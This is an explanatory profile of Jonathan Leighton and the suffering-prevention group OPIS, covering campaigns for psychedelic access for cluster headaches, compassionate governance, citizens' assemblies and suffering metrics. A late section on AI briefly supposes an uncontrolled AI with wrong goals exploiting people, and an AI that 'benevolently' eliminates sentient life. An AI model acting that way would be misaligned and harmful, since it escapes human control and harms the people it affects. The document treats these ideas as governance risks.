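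Many patients have instead tried psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", or LSD and related psychedelics, which are illegal in most countries. In a November policy paper, *Legalising access to psilocybin to end the agony of cluster headaches*, Leighton (2020) called on governments to remove the legal barriers. The philosophers Peter Singer, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp, the drug researcher David Nutt and several neurologists co-signed it. The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network that promotes open debate on drug policy, helped to publicise it. OPIS is a member of the network (IDPC, *Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS)*).

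In *Removing the legal barriers to treating the excruciating pain of cluster headaches*, Leighton summarises the paper's three recommendations. Governments should let doctors prescribe psilocybin and similar substances for cluster headaches and ensure a legal supply. They should stop prosecuting diagnosed patients who obtain small amounts to treat themselves. He offers a further option of general decriminalisation or legalisation, with a drug policy based on reducing harm. This last proposal needs much more support than the others because it affects everyone who uses drugs, not only people in extreme pain.

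Leighton favors acting before large trials mainly because the pain is so severe. He argues that giving patients access would be essential even if there were doubts about whether the drugs worked, since the attacks are devastating and the drugs relatively safe. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but it makes his case depend heavily on the drugs' safety.

He also expresses great confidence that the drugs work. The policy paper calls it "vanishingly improbable" that so many patients independently observed a dramatic effect because of chance or artefact. Chance is an unlikely explanation for so many reports, but an artefact is harder to exclude because the same one can affect all the patients at once. For example, episodic bouts end on their own, and people whose attacks stopped may be more likely to answer a survey or post in a support group.

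This explanation is less convincing for reports of a drug that stops an attack within moments. OPIS quotes an interim analysis of a survey of 85 people who had used DMT, another psychedelic, during attacks. Most said it eliminated the pain completely, and over half said it worked in under 30 seconds. An hour-long attack would rarely end by coincidence in that half-minute, although people for whom DMT failed may have been less likely to take part.

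### The Zurich case series and the trials

Switzerland lets doctors prescribe psychedelics in exceptional cases, and Livia Granata has used them to treat cluster headache patients at her pain clinic in Zurich. In May 2025 Leighton, Lau, Savdo and Granata published a case series on nine of these patients in the journal *Cephalalgia Reports*. Paquette and colleagues report that attacks stopped in six of the nine after treatment with psilocybin or LSD, and that the patients tolerated both drugs well.

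A case series describes what happened to a group of patients after treatment. It has no control group of similar patients who did not receive the drug, so it cannot show what would have happened without it. If a patient's bout would naturally last eight weeks and treatment starts in the sixth, the attacks will stop about two weeks later even if the drug does nothing. Patients also tend to seek a new treatment when their attacks are at their worst, so some improvement is likely afterward. Hope can also affect how they rate their pain. Natural recovery is a weaker explanation in chronic patients, who have few breaks from attacks.

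Nine patients are also too few to establish safety. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in ten, a group of nine would have about a 39% chance of showing no cases. The authors also had a stake in the result, since Leighton had campaigned for the treatment for years and Granata provided it. This makes independent trials more important, though it is no reason to doubt what they recorded.

The first controlled trial was *Exploratory investigation of a patient-informed low-dose psilocybin pulse regimen* (2022). The researchers assigned patients at random to psilocybin or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had received which. The trial had 16 patients, according to the review *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation*. Attacks fell by about 30% in the three weeks after treatment began, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten people later took part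 in an extension of the trial, which had no placebo group. All ten received psilocybin, and their attacks fell by about half compared with before.

A Danish study published in 2024 found a drop of about 30% in chronic patients. Paquette and colleagues call it a randomised controlled trial, but OPIS seems to be referring to the same study when it describes a small "open-label" one, in which patients know what they are taking. The review *A narrative exploration of psilocybin’s potential in mental health* reports the drop as a change from the patients' own starting point, which suggests that the study was open-label, as OPIS says.

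| Study | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin trial, 2022 | 16 | Placebo group | About 30% fewer attacks, not statistically significant |
| Extension of that trial, 2024 | 10 | The same patients before treatment | About 50% fewer attacks |
| Danish psilocybin study, 2024 | A small group | The same patients before treatment | About 30% fewer attacks; one patient had none for 21 weeks |
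| Zurich case series, 2025 | 9 | No control group | Attacks stopped in six patients |
| Dutch LSD trial, began in 2025 | 65 planned | Placebo group | No results yet |

Sceptics object that these studies are too small to justify making psychedelics a standard treatment, especially as psilocybin may carry a small risk of psychosis. Supporters reply that cluster headache research gets very little money for such a severe condition, so patients could wait a long time for large trials. The sceptics' objection is strong against routine approval, which requires a good estimate of how many patients benefit, but weaker against supervised access for patients who have run out of other options, which is the more limited part of what OPIS wants.

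A better test is under way in the Netherlands, where Radboud University Medical Center's *LSD to Improve Cluster Headache Impact Trial* is comparing LSD with a placebo in patients with chronic cluster headache. The researchers record attacks for four weeks before treatment and five weeks afterwards.

### The Canadian patient

Jody Lance, a former land surveyor from Alberta, had tried many treatments for cluster headaches when his neurologist, William Davenport, suggested psilocybin mushrooms. He still had some attacks after taking them, but he could leave the house again. In July 2023 the two asked Health Canada, the federal health department, for a legal supply through its Special Access Program, which can provide unapproved drugs in emergencies. By that November the program had authorised 153 requests for psilocybin, none of them for cluster headaches.

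Health Canada refused. The official who made the decision accepted that psilocybin had worked for Lance but wanted at least one clinical trial with favourable results. Davenport replied that Lance's own response was stronger evidence than a trial, which shows only that a treatment is likely to help some people. He had a point about treating Lance, because a patient's repeated use of a drug gives direct evidence of how he responds to it, though little evidence of how anyone else would.

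The Federal Court of Canada (2024) found the refusal unreasonable on 24 May. Lance and Davenport conceded that good trials had not confirmed that psilocybin works for cluster headaches, and the court did not rule that it does. The judge found that the official had not properly considered why the alternatives were unsuitable for Lance, and had ignored the argument that a refusal affected his constitutional rights to life, liberty and security of the person. The judge sent the request to a different official for a new decision, which the government's lawyer promised within two weeks.

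OPIS dates the approval to 7 June 2024, two weeks after the judgment. Lance became the first cluster headache patient to gain access through the program, as the magazine DoubleBlind also reported. OPIS says this resulted from its partnership with TheraPsil, a Canadian non-profit that helps patients obtain psilocybin. In describing the request, the court said that TheraPsil's legal adviser wrote the legal arguments and a pharmacist who worked with TheraPsil supplied evidence, but it did not mention OPIS. OPIS may well have helped in other ways, but only OPIS itself has reported its role.

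### Later campaigning

OPIS has also worked with patient groups such as Clusterbusters in the United States and the Finnish Horton Association. OPIS is associated with ClusterFree, a 2025 initiative that asks governments in an open letter to let patients treat their pain legally with psychedelics. By December 2025 the letter had 663 signatures from 45 countries, including 175 from patients. That month Singer, who had signed the policy paper five years earlier, discussed the Zurich case series in an article for the opinion website Project Syndicate.

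In November 2026 OPIS sent a submission to an expert panel set up by the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The submission asks the panel to endorse compassionate medical access to controlled substances, with clear national procedures and prompt decisions, and to make inadequately relieved suffering central to deciding who qualifies. It also recommends letting patients take the drugs at home when medically appropriate, because a cluster headache attack can begin suddenly and may end before the patient can reach a clinic.

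## Compassionate governance and Leighton's present role

In late 2022, shortly before *The Tango of Ethics* appeared, Leighton said he wanted OPIS to change direction because its campaigns for morphine and psychedelics were relatively narrow. He thought OPIS could have far more impact in the long term by influencing the principles governments act on, so that every major cause of intense suffering would get attention.

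The pain relief campaigns show why compassionate governance appealed to him. Each new drug or country needs a new campaign, and in Burkina Faso the work had to start again with each new minister. A government that already gave priority to severe suffering would look for such problems itself. But success is harder to recognise with this approach. It is clear whether Jody Lance has a legal supply of psilocybin, but very difficult to tell whether a guide for governments has spared anyone pain.

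Leighton also worried about "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. A totalitarian state might use AI to make itself permanent, and extreme suffering could then continue far into the future. MacAskill had argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that locking in the values of any time or place would be terrible in many respects, and that humanity should reflect for much longer first. Leighton replied that there may not be time, and that the main principles are already known: extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it, people have needs that others should help to meet, and cooperation usually works better than confrontation.

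Entrenching these principles seems fairly safe because few people would reject them, but they also settle very little. Leighton's more distinctive claim, that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, is much more controversial, and entrenching it would carry the risk MacAskill describes.

In 2022 OPIS planned a report and a full-length film as part of its new direction. By late 2023 its team was working on a "guide to compassionate governance and systemic change", according to *World Governance Approaches to Suffering*, a chapter in an online book by the group Partners for a Global Management of Suffering. OPIS also planned a manifesto, a report on suffering worldwide, and publicity stunts with "Banksy-style intrigue". Early in 2024 Leighton told Sentientism that his goal was to "bring compassion into politics and governance". The guide, the main publication of the new direction,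 came out in June 2025, about two and a half years after the change. OPIS now describes promoting the ethics and principles of a more compassionate world as its primary focus, though it has continued to campaign for pain relief.

### The 2025 guide

In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Leighton says he wrote *Compassionate Governance: A Strategic Guide to Preventing and Alleviating Global Suffering*. The guide is partly a compilation of ideas from specialists such as Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, and excerpts from interviews by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. It covers ethics, why societies fail to cooperate, government reforms, specific policies and advice on building a movement.

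Its proposals for democracy include moving away from first-past-the-post elections, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Leighton also wants more open-source government and wider use of citizens' assemblies.

His approach to trust and conflict starts from people's needs. He told Sentientism that people tend to become more responsive when they feel that others are listening to them and addressing their needs. OPIS had just tried to apply this idea to Israel and Palestine. According to its *Promoting compassionate governance*, OPIS held a webinar on 17 January 2024 with four peace-builders, including Maoz Inon, an Israeli whose parents Hamas killed in the 7 October 2023 attack. Inon's work is evidence that someone can respond to a terrible loss by seeking peace. But all the speakers already believed that peace was possible, so the event could not show whether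 listening changes people who don't believe that.

Leighton applies game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to rivals who do not trust each other. He draws on the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger and on Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* explains that Schmachtenberger regards coordination failures as a common cause of many catastrophic risks. Together, these connected risks are called the "metacrisis".

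Leighton wants international institutions that change states' incentives so that cooperation is the better choice, without creating a world dictatorship. In an invented example, two states can each hold back or race ahead with a dangerous technology. If both hold back, each gains 3, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so they both race and get 1 instead of 3. With a penalty of 2 for racing, each would do better by holding back. A state that raced would get 2 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and minus 1 instead of 0 against a racing one.

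The specific policies include ending criminal penalties for personal drug use. The extract in IDPC's *Guide to compassionate governance* (2025) points out that these penalties imprison users, discourage people with a dependence from seeking help, and make cluster headache patients afraid of prosecution. But Leighton begins with personal freedom, quoting his first book's argument that the state should not punish acts without victims. An argument based only on suffering would depend on whether legal change would increase addiction, and by how much, while the argument from freedom depends much less on this.

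### How a citizens' assembly would work

In elections, voters have to choose between whole party platforms, and politicians have to think about the next election. An issue that matters enormously to a small group can easily be neglected, and animals have no vote. Leighton favours citizens' assemblies because he expects them to make decisions more transparent and evidence-based, and to let people consider one issue at a time.

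A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to be broadly representative of a community. According to DemNext, an organisation that promotes the method, members spend considerable time learning about an issue and discussing it with facilitators' help, then look for common ground and make recommendations. In Denizen's podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies*, DemNext's founder Claudia Chwalisz says the lottery removes many of the incentives that come with elections. Members cannot stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to finance and less reason to please lobbyists.

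Suppose a government asked an assembly of a hundred residents whether to ban cages for hens. The residents might hear from farmers, vets, low-income shoppers and scientists who study pain in birds, and then recommend a ban phased in over ten years, with money to help farmers convert their barns. If the government accepted the recommendation, hens would suffer less because of a decision that the main parties might have avoided for fear of losing rural seats.

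This depends on the government's cooperation, since a government that does not care about hens can decline to hold an assembly. DemNext's *Before the Assembly* says that members take part mainly because a public institution has committed to take their recommendations into account.

The members may also disagree with Leighton. A lottery removes some of the reasons politicians neglect suffering, but the hundred residents might still decide that cheap eggs matter more. OPIS wants assemblies to represent all suffering beings, which presumably means that someone would speak for the hens. This would make a ban more likely but not certain. Instructing the members to put intense suffering first would make a ban more likely still, but it would take the most important decision away from them.

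### Measuring the worst suffering

Leighton also wants governments to change what they measure. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by the person's health, or the WELLBY, which counts changes in life satisfaction. He objects that these can hide short periods of agony. He proposed two others in *The Tango of Ethics*, Years Lived with Severe Suffering and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering, based on his thresholds of about 7 out of 10 for severe suffering and 9 for extreme suffering.

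A hypothetical patient has three one-hour cluster headache attacks a day for 60 days, each rated 10 out of 10, and no suffering for the rest of the year. The attacks last 180 hours in total, so the patient's average suffering over the year is about 0.2. Someone with constant mild discomfort, rated 1, would have an average about five times as high. On Leighton's measure of extreme suffering, the patient would have 7.5 days and the other person none. If every day with an attack counted as a full day, the patient would have 60, so the result depends heavily on how the measure is defined.

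OPIS has tested some of these ideas in a pilot survey of 485 people, which it describes in *How to quantify global human suffering?*. Respondents estimated their own past suffering. The organisers recruited partly through patient support groups, so the results cannot show how common extreme suffering is in the general population.

In an online discussion about why people who regularly experienced extreme suffering still rated their satisfaction with life at around 5 out of 10, Leighton replied that evaluating a life is different from experiencing it, and that people who learn to stay positive cope better. A critic could say that these people know how bad the agony is and still think other things in their lives partly make up for it. Leighton answers that their rating reflects human biases and does not make it good to create more people who will suffer unbearably. His answer is a reason not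 to use life satisfaction as the only measure, but accepting it also means overruling the judgement of people who know the suffering at first hand.

### Artificial minds and the values of AI

Leighton believes that any being able to suffer deserves moral concern, including an artificial one. He was puzzled when MacAskill listed the moral status of artificial beings among the unanswered questions in ethics. He thinks the difficult question is which systems can suffer.

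Researchers disagree about whether AIs can suffer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that they cannot, because large language models have no equivalent of the drives and feelings that evolution gave animals. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) leaves the possibility open and repeats Metzinger's warning that if AI systems can suffer, people could copy them and run them at high speed, causing suffering on an unprecedented scale. The evolutionary argument may well be right about language models, but developers could build other systems that have something like drives, and Leighton's concern extends to those future systems.

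Leighton said in the Sentientism interview that once something becomes possible, someone will probably create it somewhere unless there is a global agreement against it. If fifty developers each had a 5% chance of creating a system that suffers, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. An agreement that completely stopped forty of them would reduce this to about 40%. A partial agreement would therefore be well worth having, but the remaining developers could still do great harm. Leighton thinks the strongest safeguard is compassionate government worldwide, since he does not regard the problem as purely technological.

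The 2025 guide calls for efforts to keep AI under human control, with arguments from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the campaign group PauseAI, among others. Leighton and David Veldran developed the subject in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), a paper released in July. They describe three kinds of risk:

- People could misuse AI, for example for surveillance and repression, or to run factory farms more efficiently.
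- An uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals could exploit people or cause suffering as a side effect.
- An uncontrolled AI could follow society's present values faithfully and preserve their faults, for example by greatly expanding factory farming.

They consider the third risk especially neglected. Researchers often use "alignment" to mean making an AI do what people want, but an AI that learned from current practice might conclude that people do not mind how farmers treat chickens. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* also finds that suffering has received comparatively little attention in AI policy, though it comes from the Center for Reducing Suffering, whose co-founder Magnus Vinding endorsed Leighton's second book.

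Leighton and Veldran want policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally. Human control would help against the second and third risks but much less against the first, because the people in control may be the ones causing the suffering. Leighton therefore cannot separate AI safety from how governments behave.

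The paper also lists the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life as a danger. Respect for people's wish to live separates xNU+ from simple negative utilitarianism, and Leighton applies it to policy here.

That month he also wrote *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* (2026) for a different readership, that of a magazine about technology and diplomacy. The article covers subjects from dying patients without morphine to autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off. He asks how anyone can build government around preventing suffering when bureaucratic inertia and short-term thinking dominate, and how to bring up compassion in a security briefing without being laughed at. The magazine's editor, Thakur, emphasises national security and voices from the Global South, so the article could reach officials who would probably never read a book on ethics.

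### Compassion and ruthless opponents

The Sentientism interviewer asked Leighton how a compassionate ethic could survive against sociopaths, totalitarians and others who act in bad faith. Appeals to compassion can sound like asking everyone to be nice, and ruthless people may take advantage of anyone who listens.

Leighton answered that most people do not want totalitarian governments or large corporations to control them, so a mass movement is possible. He added that it is not enough to "talk peace and love" without considering the dynamics and mathematics of the system. In the arms race example, this means states need a way to detect and penalize racing, since an appeal to conscience would not change a ruthless state's incentives.

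The interviewer went further and suggested that compassionate people may sometimes need more power than their opponents and may even have to use force. The published notes do not record whether Leighton agreed. His framework could allow force that prevented much worse suffering, but he emphasises that violence creates fear and further conflict.

A mass movement is most promising where people can organise and vote. It is much less promising under a government that uses AI to watch and punish its citizens, one of the dangers Leighton and Veldran list. Leighton's answer is therefore better suited to preventing such a government than to removing one. This fits his view that the work is urgent, but democracies would still have to deal with states that are already authoritarian.

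### Current work

Leighton is still executive director of OPIS and also works independently as a writer, speaker and consultant. He now spends much of his time in Athens. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he occasionally runs workshops on compassion and ethics, and he has discussed ethical governance on *The Humanimal Connection* podcast. Under his direction, OPIS has joined the Coalition for a Global Citizens' Assembly and supports Compassion in Politics, a cross-party British organisation.

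His most recent dated publication appears to be the paper with Veldran, which they announced on 14 July 2026, four days after the magazine article.
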